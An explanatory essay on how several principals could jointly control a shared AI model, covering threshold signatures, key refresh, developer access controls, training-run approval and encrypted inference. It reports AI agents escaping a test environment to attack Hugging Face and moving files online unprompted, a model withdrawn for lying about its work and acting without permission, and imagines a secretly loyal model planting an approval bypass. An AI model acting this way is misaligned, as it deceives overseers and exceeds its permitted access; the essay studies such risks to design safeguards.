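FROST is a threshold version of the widely used Schnorr signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, specifies the protocol. It represents the consensus of a research group on internet cryptography but is not a standard.

A lone Schnorr signer has a secret key s. For each message she picks a fresh random number r and publishes a disguised version of it. She then hashes that version, her public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of the disguised r and the number r + c·s. The r hides the key, but anyone could solve for s if she signed two messages with the same r, so she must never reuse r.

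FROST splits both r and s among the signers. A coordinator, which can be one of the principals or a server, relays messages between them.

1. In round one, each key holder draws two random numbers, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator disguised versions called commitments.

2. In round two, the coordinator sends each key holder the message and everyone's commitments. The key holder confirms that her own commitments are on the list and calculates the challenge. She multiplies the challenge by her share and her multiplier, adds her random numbers, and returns the result, which is called a signature share. The coordinator adds up the signature shares.

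Suppose the challenge is 10. Leaving out the random numbers, A contributes 10·4·67, which is 61 modulo 97. B, C and D contribute 85, 5 and 75. The four contributions add up to 226, which is 32 modulo 97. A single signer holding the key 42 would get the same result, since 10·42 is also 32 modulo 97, but none of the four has that key. Without the random numbers, the coordinator could work backwards from 61 to A's share.

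Earlier Schnorr schemes of this kind were open to forgery, so each key holder draws two random numbers. FROST multiplies one of them by a "binding factor", a hash of the message, the group's public key and the full list of commitments. This makes a signature share useless for any message or set of signers other than the ones it was made for. Key holders must delete their random numbers after signing.

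If A runs the coordinator, it can choose which principals take part, delay a signature or refuse to publish it, but it cannot forge one. It also chooses the message to be signed. FROST does not check that this is the message the principals voted on, so each key holder's device must check this before signing.

One bad signature share makes the whole signature invalid. The coordinator can then test the shares one by one to find who sent the bad one, but the protocol cannot identify a key holder who never replies. If D sabotages a signature, the others can run the protocol again with E. If D and E both sabotage it, they block the decision, which they could also do under the four-vote rule by withholding their votes.

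### Stolen shares and departing members

Unless the shares are replaced, each one stays valid for as long as the key does. A thief who copies a different share each year will have four after four years, enough to recover the key. Shamir noted the remedy in 1979, which is to choose a new cubic with the same value at zero. This gives everyone new shares of the same secret, and the old shares cannot be combined with the new ones.

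Herzberg and colleagues turned this into a protocol that needs no dealer. At the start of each period, which might be a week, each key holder picks a random cubic whose value at zero is 0 and sends each of the others a point on it. Everyone adds the points to her share and erases the old share. Suppose the five cubics add up to 10x + 20x² + 30x³. The shares 67, 39, 85, 41 and 34 become 30, 88, 38, 90 and 66, and 4·30 − 6·88 + 4·38 − 90 is still 42 modulo 97. A thief who combines the old shares of A and B with the new shares of C and D gets 96 instead of 42. Herzberg and colleagues point out that if a secret has to last five years, weekly refreshes give a thief one week, rather than five years, to steal enough shares.

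Their guarantees do not extend to a four-of-five key. They assume that even if an attacker controls one fewer key holder than the quota, the honest ones can rebuild the key. This holds for a quota of three, where two dishonest key holders leave three honest ones, but not for a quota of four, where three dishonest ones leave only two. The refresh arithmetic still works for a quota of four and keeps the key secret if everyone follows the protocol. But two key holders can destroy the key by deleting their shares or replacing them with nonsense. Every supermajority quota has this weakness, because fewer key holders are needed to block an action than to approve it.

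The protocol also needs a common clock and prompt message delivery, which A could exploit as the network's host. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh protocol for networks without such timing guarantees. It withstands some attacks that slow processors or delay messages.

When the membership changes, the principals can move the key to a new curve, which is called resharing. Suppose they admit a sixth principal, F, and raise the quota to five of six. Four of the old key holders each treat their share as a secret and split it among all six. Each of the six then combines the pieces she received, using the multipliers 4, −6, 4 and −1. The new curve has a higher degree, so it takes five new shares to rebuild the key. The key and its public key stay the same, so nobody has to encrypt the weights again.

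Resharing does not disable the old shares, because the key stays the same. If A, B, C and D secretly keep theirs, then 67, 39, 85 and 41 still give 42, and the four can open the file under the old quota, whatever the charter now requires. Shamir observed that a departing executive's piece is gone only when she has made it inaccessible even to herself, and nobody can prove that she has deleted every copy. Resharing fails only when a full quorum from the same period keeps its old shares. One former member who keeps hers is harmless as long as enough of the others erase theirs, because her old share does not fit the new curve.

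For a signing key, the principals can deal with this by generating a new key and telling every verifier to reject the old one. They have no complete remedy for a decryption key, because even if they encrypt the weights again under a new key, a former quorum that kept a copy of the old encrypted file can still open it.

### One signature or several

The five principals could use a multi-signature instead of splitting a signing key and producing a single threshold signature with a scheme such as FROST. In a multi-signature, each key holder signs with her own key, and the verifier counts the valid signatures against the quota. Boneh and Komlo note in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* that multi-signatures are widely used in Bitcoin.

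| | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see which holders signed | Anyone who checks the signatures | Only those involved in the signing |
| How the quota changes | Someone updates the verifier's rule; the keys stay the same | The holders reshare the key, or generate a new one |
| What a verifier must know | Every holder's public key, and the quota | One public key |
| Setup | Each holder makes her own key | A dealer or distributed key generation |
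| Size | Grows with the number of signers in the simple version | The same as one ordinary signature |

In one of Boneh and Komlo's examples, three of five bank executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank needs to know which three approved it. In another example, secrecy is better because a company that splits a web server's key among several machines may not want attackers to learn how many machines they must break into.

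Some schemes fall between the two columns. In *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, Micali, Ohta and Reyzin define signatures that any subgroup can produce efficiently and that prove to any verifier which members signed. Boneh and Komlo propose a hybrid whose signatures hide the signers and the quota from the public but can be traced to the signers with a tracing key, which several parties can share. That key traces only signatures, so tracing a leaked share of the signing key requires other methods.

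For decisions about a shared AI, the multi-signature seems the better default. It records who voted to release the weights, which the principals will want to know. The same five keys can also serve both ordinary and major decisions, unlike a single split key. Multi-signatures also make one kind of abuse traceable. With a threshold signature, any four key holders could rebuild the signing key and give it to A, who could then produce signatures alone that look exactly like the group's. With separate keys, the four would have to give A their private keys, and every later signature would identify them.

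Neither kind of signature protects against someone who can edit the verifier, because they can replace a single public key as easily as a list of five. Threshold signatures are most useful where a verifier accepts only one ordinary signature. This is true of some devices and older software, and perhaps of chips that check for approval before they run.

### Standards and quantum computers

A large quantum computer could forge Schnorr signatures, including FROST's. It would also defeat the toy decryption scheme above, which hides its secrets the same way. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035. Principals who expect to share an AI for longer than that need replacements. Replacing the encryption is more urgent, because a thief can copy the encrypted weights now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. A forged signature, by contrast,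 is useful only while verifiers still accept that kind of signature.

Threshold schemes have no NIST standard yet. In January, Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invited researchers to submit specifications, working code and performance tests. NIST aims to build a public collection of reference material that may inform later recommendations. Each team must first present a preview. NIST lists 60 previews in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24, the last ending with talks on 13 October 2026. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October, but NIST now says it will confirm the dates only after those talks. Brandão and Peralta expect NIST's first report on the submissions around 2027, so the principals should not count on an officially recommended scheme for some years.

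The list includes FROST and several other ways to split Schnorr signatures. It also includes Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, three threshold versions of ML-DSA, which is NIST's main signature standard for resisting quantum computers. The Mithril and TALUS teams both report patents or pending patents that may apply. *LaTSEC* (2026), a scheme designed to identify misbehaving signers without extra rounds of messages, is listed under signature types that NIST has not standardised.

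ML-DSA is much harder to split than a Schnorr signature. *TALUS* (2026) explains that a signer has to test each candidate signature and try again if it fails, and that the test depends on the secret key. A single computer does this easily, but a group whose members each hold only a share of the key has to run the test jointly, which takes several rounds of messages in earlier compatible schemes. One scheme in the *TALUS* comparison needs 14 rounds for each attempt, while FROST needs two rounds for a finished signature.

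The multipliers are also a problem because an ML-DSA signature is valid only if the numbers in it stay small, and multipliers such as 28 and 51 in the example above make them larger. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes an earlier approach that hides this effect with a large amount of random noise. It works for any quota, but its signatures are about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size, and ordinary ML-DSA verifiers do not accept them.

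TALUS produces standard signatures and comes in two versions. One relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, so the principals would have to trust the hardware. The other needs no enclave but requires n to be at least 2k − 1. With five key holders, that allows a quota of three but not four, and no group can use it to enforce a supermajority. This limit, like the one on Herzberg and colleagues' refresh protocol, comes from assuming that most key holders are honest. A quota of four is meant to protect against three dishonest principals out of five, so the principals should check for this assumption in any scheme they consider.

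The principals can avoid this problem by using ordinary ML-DSA in a multi-signature. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), an ML-DSA signature is 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. That size is a drawback for a blockchain that stores huge numbers of signatures, but four of the middle size total about 13 kilobytes, which is trivial next to a file of model weights and less than a single signature from the noise-based scheme. The principals could also require each key holder to provide both an older type of signature and an ML-DSA signature, in case one of the two turns out to be weak. Brandão and Peralta say that the 2035 deadline does not rule out such combinations.

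### Opening once and signing each time

Suppose that on Monday four principals agree to run version 7 of the model and E does not. Either B or C could still block the decryption by joining E, but the four combine their partial decryptions, and the machines on A's premises load the weights. On Tuesday, B and C change their minds. Their shares give them no power over the running copy. They can refuse to decrypt the file again, but A doesn't need another decryption while the weights are loaded.

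A signature can be required for every later decision. If the machines run the model only with a signed approval that names the version, the purpose and an expiry date, B and C can decline to sign the next approval. The principals who want to keep the AI running then need four signatures for each new approval, and any two principals can stop it by withholding theirs. After a one-off decryption, those who want to stop the AI have to win a vote and then get A to obey it.

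An encrypted file stays unreadable even if nobody guards it, whereas a missing signature stops A only if some program or device that A cannot alter will not act without one. The principals therefore need both encryption for the stored weights and signatures for each decision after the weights are unlocked.

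## Multi-party approval inside AI developers

Some AI developers already use the simplest form of multi-party authorization, in which an employee needs one other person's approval before accessing the model weights. They enforce this with access-control software instead of a split key.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) calls for such controls, comparing them to a vault that opens only with two people's keys and to double checks in manufacturing, food safety and finance. In the design it recommends, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this design for every system that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models, and suggested that governments could require it in their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

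### One request for access

Anthropic put a version of this into practice in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for its more capable models. Suppose an engineer needs the weights to find out why a model is running slowly. As Anthropic describes the system, her request goes through these steps:

1. She proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she carries, so a thief who has only her password gets no further.
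2. She writes a justification.
3. A second person approves or refuses the request when she makes it. An approval from last month does not count.
4. The system gives her access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.
5. Security staff collect logs in one place, where software searches them for unusual behaviour, and they monitor access to the weights in particular.

Anthropic claims only that an attacker who takes over one employee's account is now less likely to reach the weights. Its report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so some controls could still be bypassed in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since introducing them.

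ASL-3 aims to stop only "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. The engineer in the example counts as sophisticated, whatever her skills, because she can request access. The second approver may still stop her, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would. Until 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the policy explicitly excluded only a narrower group, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

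The excluded group therefore includes the privileged insiders whom the five principals have most reason to worry about. The definition also does not make clear whether a cloud company's technicians count as insiders, since their employer's machines process the weights. If they do, the standard would exclude A's technicians too.

### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND (2024) drew on interviews with security and AI experts to define five security levels for model weights. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

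| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls on people with access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant staff have access, and a log records who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys, and logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code, several for a full copy of the weights, and limits on how many people have access |
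| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | A built-in delay for review, logs protected by hardware, and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters, and no back-up route to a lost key |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2, but SL3 is the first level to address them. It requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this approval with a "force submit" button, by opening the files directly or by exploiting a known bug. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must also approve each full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre.

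RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

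The limit on output protects the weights from people who already have approval. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. A single researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and 50 researchers working together would need 20 months. But a compressed or partial copy may work well enough, so RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which means the 50 researchers would need at most two months. With ASL-3, Anthropic introduced a preliminary limit of this kind, which it described as more experimental than its other controls.

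These levels summarise expert judgement, and no experiment has shown that SL3 stops a determined insider. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. That matters to the five principals if A is a powerful state, since A already has the machines in its own building.

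### Leaks and breaches so far

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Mistral and Meta.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article syndicated in DT Next, reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them read employees' internal messages, and further flaws that would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings, while OpenAI said it took immediate action. These flaws did not involve weights, but an attacker could use internal messages to learn who approves access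 and what a convincing request looks like.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI has since reduced standing privileges (the permanent permissions that Anthropic had argued against in 2023), isolated untrusted code more strongly, and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

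### Why this is weaker than a split key

The administrator of an approval system can change it. RAND's two-approver rule makes such changes harder, but an administrator with enough control of the underlying machines can replace the approval program altogether. With a split key, the same administrator would have only an encrypted file.

The approvers also work for the same employer. If 20 people may copy the weights and any of them may approve another's request, any of 190 pairs could copy the weights together. Adding an executive to the required approvers, as RAND recommends, rules out most of those pairs but does not protect against the executives themselves. Under the four-vote rule, all 20 count as one principal.

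An employer can also overrule or remove people who object. DT Next reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. In October, Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whatever the reason, a company can dismiss its own approver at short notice, but A cannot dismiss a key holder who works for B.

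Finally, a developer that serves customers around the clock always has readable weights on some running machine, and an engineer who controls that machine may be able to copy them without filing a request. Splitting the key does not prevent this while the model is running. Secure enclaves could reduce the risk by releasing the weights only to approved software.

Multi-party authorization would be more useful to the principals if the approvers came from different principals. Pairs of staff could still approve routine access, since four governments could not realistically approve every engineer's request to fix a slow model. The principals could require four of their signatures for two rarer events: making a full copy of the weights and changing the approval software. An administrator would then need four principals to agree to shorten the list of approvers. Even so, A could replace the software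 on its own machines, but it could no longer pass the change off as ordinary maintenance. It would have to break the rules openly or hide what it had done.

### Approving a training run

Controls on access protect a file that already exists, whereas a training run creates a new one. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose, publicly or to trusted partners, before a frontier run begins. The list includes the expected dates, the amount of computing, a description of the data, the capabilities the company expects and its plan for monitoring risks. The paper proposes these items for disclosure, but the five principals could put them into a message that four of them must sign:

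- fingerprints of the training code and of the model from which the run starts;
- a fingerprint of the data, with a description that covers, for example, biological sequences and precautions against poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to corrupt the model;
- a maximum amount of computing and an end date;
- the tests that staff will run during and after training, and the results that would oblige them to stop.

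A program can compare the fingerprints and count the chip-hours, but it can't tell whether the data is described honestly or whether the tests are good. Each principal therefore needs experts who can judge the plan before its key holder signs.

However carefully the principals review a training run before signing, they can approve only the process. The final weights do not exist when the run starts, so the principals cannot sign a fingerprint of them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model's attempts form part of the training data, so that part does not exist at the start either. The principals can approve the tasks and the scoring program but not what the model will learn from them.

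OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. The company's head of safety systems gave these reasons in a Wall Street Journal report, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI found these faults by testing the model after training, so having four principals sign the training plan beforehand would not have revealed them.

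The principals therefore need a second vote after training, on a message containing the fingerprint of the finished weights and the test results. For a long run, they could also make the first approval expire at each checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the program saves during training. The program could encrypt every checkpoint with the group's public key, so that opening one would require four key holders. The weights in use would still be readable on the training machines, so the technicians there might be able to copy or use the new model before the second vote.

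The second vote also needs a reliable link between the finished file and the approved plan. Anthropic's 2023 proposal would adapt existing standards for secure software development so that anyone could trace a deployed model back to the company that built it. If the records used for tracing also named the training code and data, the principals could check that the model came from the run they had approved. Whoever keeps the records could falsify them, so the principals should not let A keep them alone.

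### Who can stop a run

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

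*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The safety case covers how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. Another team member then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Three senior people review the result: the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

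As a voting rule, this is stricter than four out of five, because all three reviewers must agree. But all three work for OpenAI, and their veto is a right under a management procedure. 卜's account describes no mechanism that makes the training machines wait for three signatures. The automatic pause is closer to a technical control, since a run stops if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, but the company's own engineers maintain it.

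Other bodies have less power. 卜 reports that internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and that auditors get enough access to check its claims. The report mentions no veto for either. OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release. It says the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them. A mandatory vote by that committee would be a stronger check, since a board can dismiss executives.

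Outside evaluators would be more independent approvers. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
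|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
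| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

All four evaluators observe and advise, but none of the terms that thezvi describes lets them stop a run or block a release. They also have less access than employees. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

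The evaluators could still influence a decision through what they publish. OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo is free to explain how any removals weaken its conclusions. A principal would learn more from such a report before voting than from the developer's own summary. But the report might arrive too late, because an outside team that works for four months cannot inspect every checkpoint while the training run continues.

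OpenAI presents the agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor can discover and report that a company has broken its own rules, but can't prevent violations unless the company also gives the auditor control over some step in training or release.

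To hold a technical veto, an evaluator would need a signing key, and the training machines would have to require its signature to start or continue a run. The five principals could write this into their access structure as "any four principals and the evaluator". An evaluator with that power could also block every run, so any four principals would need to be able to replace it. The principals would also have to pay it jointly, because an evaluator that depended on A for its income would give A influence over the evaluator's signature as well as its own.

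### When AI agents make the requests

Two-person approval relies on both people understanding what they approve, which is less likely when AI agents write most of the code. For example, an agent could draft a change to the approval software, an engineer could submit it under her own name, and a busy colleague could approve it after reading another agent's summary. The log would list two people even though neither may have read the change.

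Anthropic was using Claude in 2025 to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time and may catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, one flaw in its training can affect both steps. A model trained to be secretly loyal to A might write a hidden bypass and then recommend approving it. The principals should count all copies of one model as a single approver, however many accounts they use.

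Agents that act with an employee's credentials create a different problem. The employee's security key proves that she was there when the session began, but an agent on her computer may then use her access until it expires. Under RAND's SL2, users authenticate again for every sensitive action, or after a short period such as 60 seconds. Software can do a lot in 60 seconds, so the first option is much safer. Approvals could also name one exact action, as signed messages can, instead of opening a session in which the agent may do anything the employee could. And each agent could have its own identity, with permission to request access but never to approve it.

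Such precautions are reasonable given what agents have already done. DT Next reports about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions, including trying to breach outside organisations and moving files onto the open internet. Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers for ASL-3 includes hackers, spies and employees but not the model itself. Anthropic addresses that danger separately and has committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that can request access to the weights is in much the same position as the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 excludes.

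AI may soon do much of the checking as well. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, including defence against other models. It also reports that OpenAI's monitoring system already passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. A human approver might then receive a request from one AI with a favourable security assessment from another. Her signature adds protection only if she can check something herself. The principals could give each key holder technical staff and checking tools that A did not supply, and reserve the four-vote rule for decisions rare enough that people have time to read what they sign.

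## Running a model without giving anyone its weights

Once four key holders have approved a run, the decrypted weights are in the memory of A's machines, where A's technicians can copy them. A can then use a copy to run the model elsewhere or fine-tune it however it likes, and the other principals can't prevent this by refusing later approvals.

To avoid this, the machines have to compute with weights that the machines' owner cannot read. They can work on shares of the weights, encrypted weights, or separate pieces of the model, or they can run the model inside a secure enclave. Of the methods that hide every weight from the owner, only enclaves run at close to normal speed, but they require the principals to trust a chip maker.

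### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. It suits neural networks fairly well, since most of the work in running one is multiplying weights by other numbers and adding the results.

In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a language model this way on three machines. They split every number into three random parts that add up to it and gave each machine two of the three. Their arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, but the example here keeps only the last two digits of each result. Suppose the machines have to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 5. The weight is split into 61, 18 and 28, which add up to 107, and the input into 40, 33 and 32, which add up to 105.

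| Machine | Parts of the weight | Parts of the input | Calculation | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61, 18 | 40, 33 | 61·40 + 18·40 + 61·33 = 5,173 | 73 |
| 2 | 18, 28 | 33, 32 | 18·33 + 28·33 + 18·32 = 2,094 | 94 |
| 3 | 28, 61 | 32, 40 | 28·32 + 61·32 + 28·40 = 3,968 | 68 |

The three results add up to 235, and the last two digits, 35, are the right answer. Multiplying one sum of three parts by another produces nine products, and each machine holds the parts needed to compute three of them.

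The machines do not add up their results, because that would reveal the answer. Each machine adds a random number to its own result, and the three random numbers, here 11, 52 and 37, cancel out. The results become 84, 46 and 5, and each machine sends a copy of its new result to one neighbour. Every machine then holds two of the three parts of 35, ready for the next step, but no machine has received the original numbers, 7 and 5, or the answer, 35.

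A network also contains nonlinear functions that additions and multiplications cannot reproduce exactly. Dong and colleagues replaced them with approximations, which changed three smaller models' scores on language tests by at most 0.011.

The method is accurate but very slow. LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, took 122 seconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word) after a four-token prompt, and 200 seconds after an eight-token prompt. Producing two tokens took 365 seconds. At that rate, a 400-token answer, about a page, would take 20 hours.

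The three machines also had an unusually good connection, with a round-trip time of a tenth of a millisecond. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) simulates a long-distance connection with a delay of 40 milliseconds and a speed of 100 megabits a second. At that speed, the 1.8 gigabytes that PUMA exchanged for one token after the longer prompt would take more than two minutes to send. Principals in different countries could pay for a faster line, but the distance between them would still delay each message.

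Any two of PUMA's machines together hold all three parts of every weight, so two operators who collude can take the model. Dong and colleagues assume that at most one operator is dishonest, and that this operator is "semi-honest", meaning it follows the protocol but studies the data it receives. A principal trying to seize the AI might not follow the protocol.

A quota of four out of five is harder to support because running the model involves multiplying shared values. Suppose the weights and inputs are shared on Shamir's cubics, where three shares reveal nothing. If each machine adds its share of a weight to its share of an input, the results lie on another cubic, and any four machines can recover the sum. But if each machine multiplies the two shares, the results lie on a curve of degree six, so recovering the product takes seven machines. In general, a quota of k needs 2k − 1 machines.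 Seven machines would support a quota of four, but four out of seven is again only a bare majority. The version of TALUS that needs no enclave has the same limit.

A technique that Beaver published in 1991 avoids this with helper numbers. The machines hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. To multiply a weight x by an input y, they reveal only x − a and y − b, which look random, and then use the identity

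xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)·(y − b).

The machines now only have to add shares and multiply them by public numbers, so a quota of four works. But anyone who knows *a* can add it to the revealed *x* − *a* to get the weight. The principals would therefore have to create the helper numbers jointly, and they would need an enormous supply because each set can be used only once.

Progress since 2023 has been modest compared with what the principals would need. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two servers with graphics processors (GPUs) and is 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best earlier system of this kind. Its tests cover BERT and GPT-style models, which are small by current standards, and it assumes that the two servers do not collude and that a dealer supplies the helper numbers. It also treats the weights as public unless it states otherwise, since its main aim is to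 hide customers' prompts. *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, reports that most tests of cryptographic methods still stop at models the size of BERT and that delays remain orders of magnitude longer than normal. For LLaMA-7B, it cites PUMA and the two-party system BumbleBee.

Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time to run very small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, even without any network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* reports tests with 11 to 63 parties. The earlier protocol it was compared with had a step that leaked private information, which had to be replaced first. Few people have had time to look for flaws in the protocols the principals would be relying on.

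### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The toy encryption that protected the file key allows a limited form of this. The encrypted file key consisted of the hint 206 and the number 276, from which four key holders could recover 100. Someone who knows neither the decryption key nor the 100 can double 276, which gives 163 modulo 389. The hint has not changed, so the mask is still 65, and dividing 163 by 65 modulo 389 gives 200, which is double the original 100.

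Fully homomorphic schemes allow both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate a whole neural network. The principals could encrypt the weights with their group's public key and give the encrypted file to A. A's machines would compute an encrypted answer, and four key holders would decrypt it together. A and two allies could not read the weights or the answers, but four key holders could read everything, including the weights.

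The most impressive speeds come from systems that solve a different problem. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of the calculation separately and added them up to estimate that Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, would need 1.61 minutes per token on a single GPU. About 60% of that time goes on "bootstrapping", a refresh that encrypted numbers need after a limited number of multiplications. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) used several GPUs to process a prompt and produce the first token from the same model in 43 seconds. They compressed the data about a hundredfold; otherwise the job would have needed 112 terabytes of memory.

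In both systems the server holds the weights in readable form and only the customer's prompt is encrypted. The principals need the weights encrypted, whether or not the prompt is. If both are encrypted, the server has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes substantially more computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Leaving the prompt readable would save work only in the first layer, because the encrypted weights make that layer's output encrypted too. A minute and a half per token is therefore an optimistic figure for a model whose weights A must not see.

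*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) comes closer to shared control. In this system, several organisations adapt a public model to a joint task, such as sorting texts into categories. Each trains on its own data, then encrypts the changes to its final layer and sends them to a server, which combines them. Nobody ever holds the combined layer in readable form. A customer runs the public part of the model, encrypts the result and sends it to the server, which applies the encrypted layer. A quorum of the organisations then converts the answer so that only she can read it. A query takes 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU. The combined models were right 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 20% to 48% for an organisation working alone.

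Only the last layer is secret, so this is still far from hiding a whole model. Kanpak and colleagues also consider training under encryption impractical at this scale, so each organisation trains without it. If the five principals train a large model in the ordinary way, somebody's machines will hold the finished weights before anyone encrypts them, and a copy made then would bypass all later protection.

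If the system gave the customer numerical scores instead of a category, she could work out the whole hidden layer from one more answer than the layer has inputs, or 769 answers for a layer with 768 inputs. The organisations therefore release only the name of the category and limit the number of queries. A full language model is much harder to reconstruct from its answers, but unlimited answers would still reveal some of what it has learned.

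For the principals, the most serious problem is that A would run the server. A dishonest server can submit a row of the hidden layer for decryption and present it as an answer. Encrypted numbers all look alike, so the quorum can't tell the difference. Kanpak and colleagues prove that security depends on an honest server whenever the key holders decrypt whatever it submits. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption does not by itself show that a server did the right calculation. The other principals could repeat the calculation themselves before decrypting, since holding the encrypted weights gives them no advantage, but this would at least double the computation.

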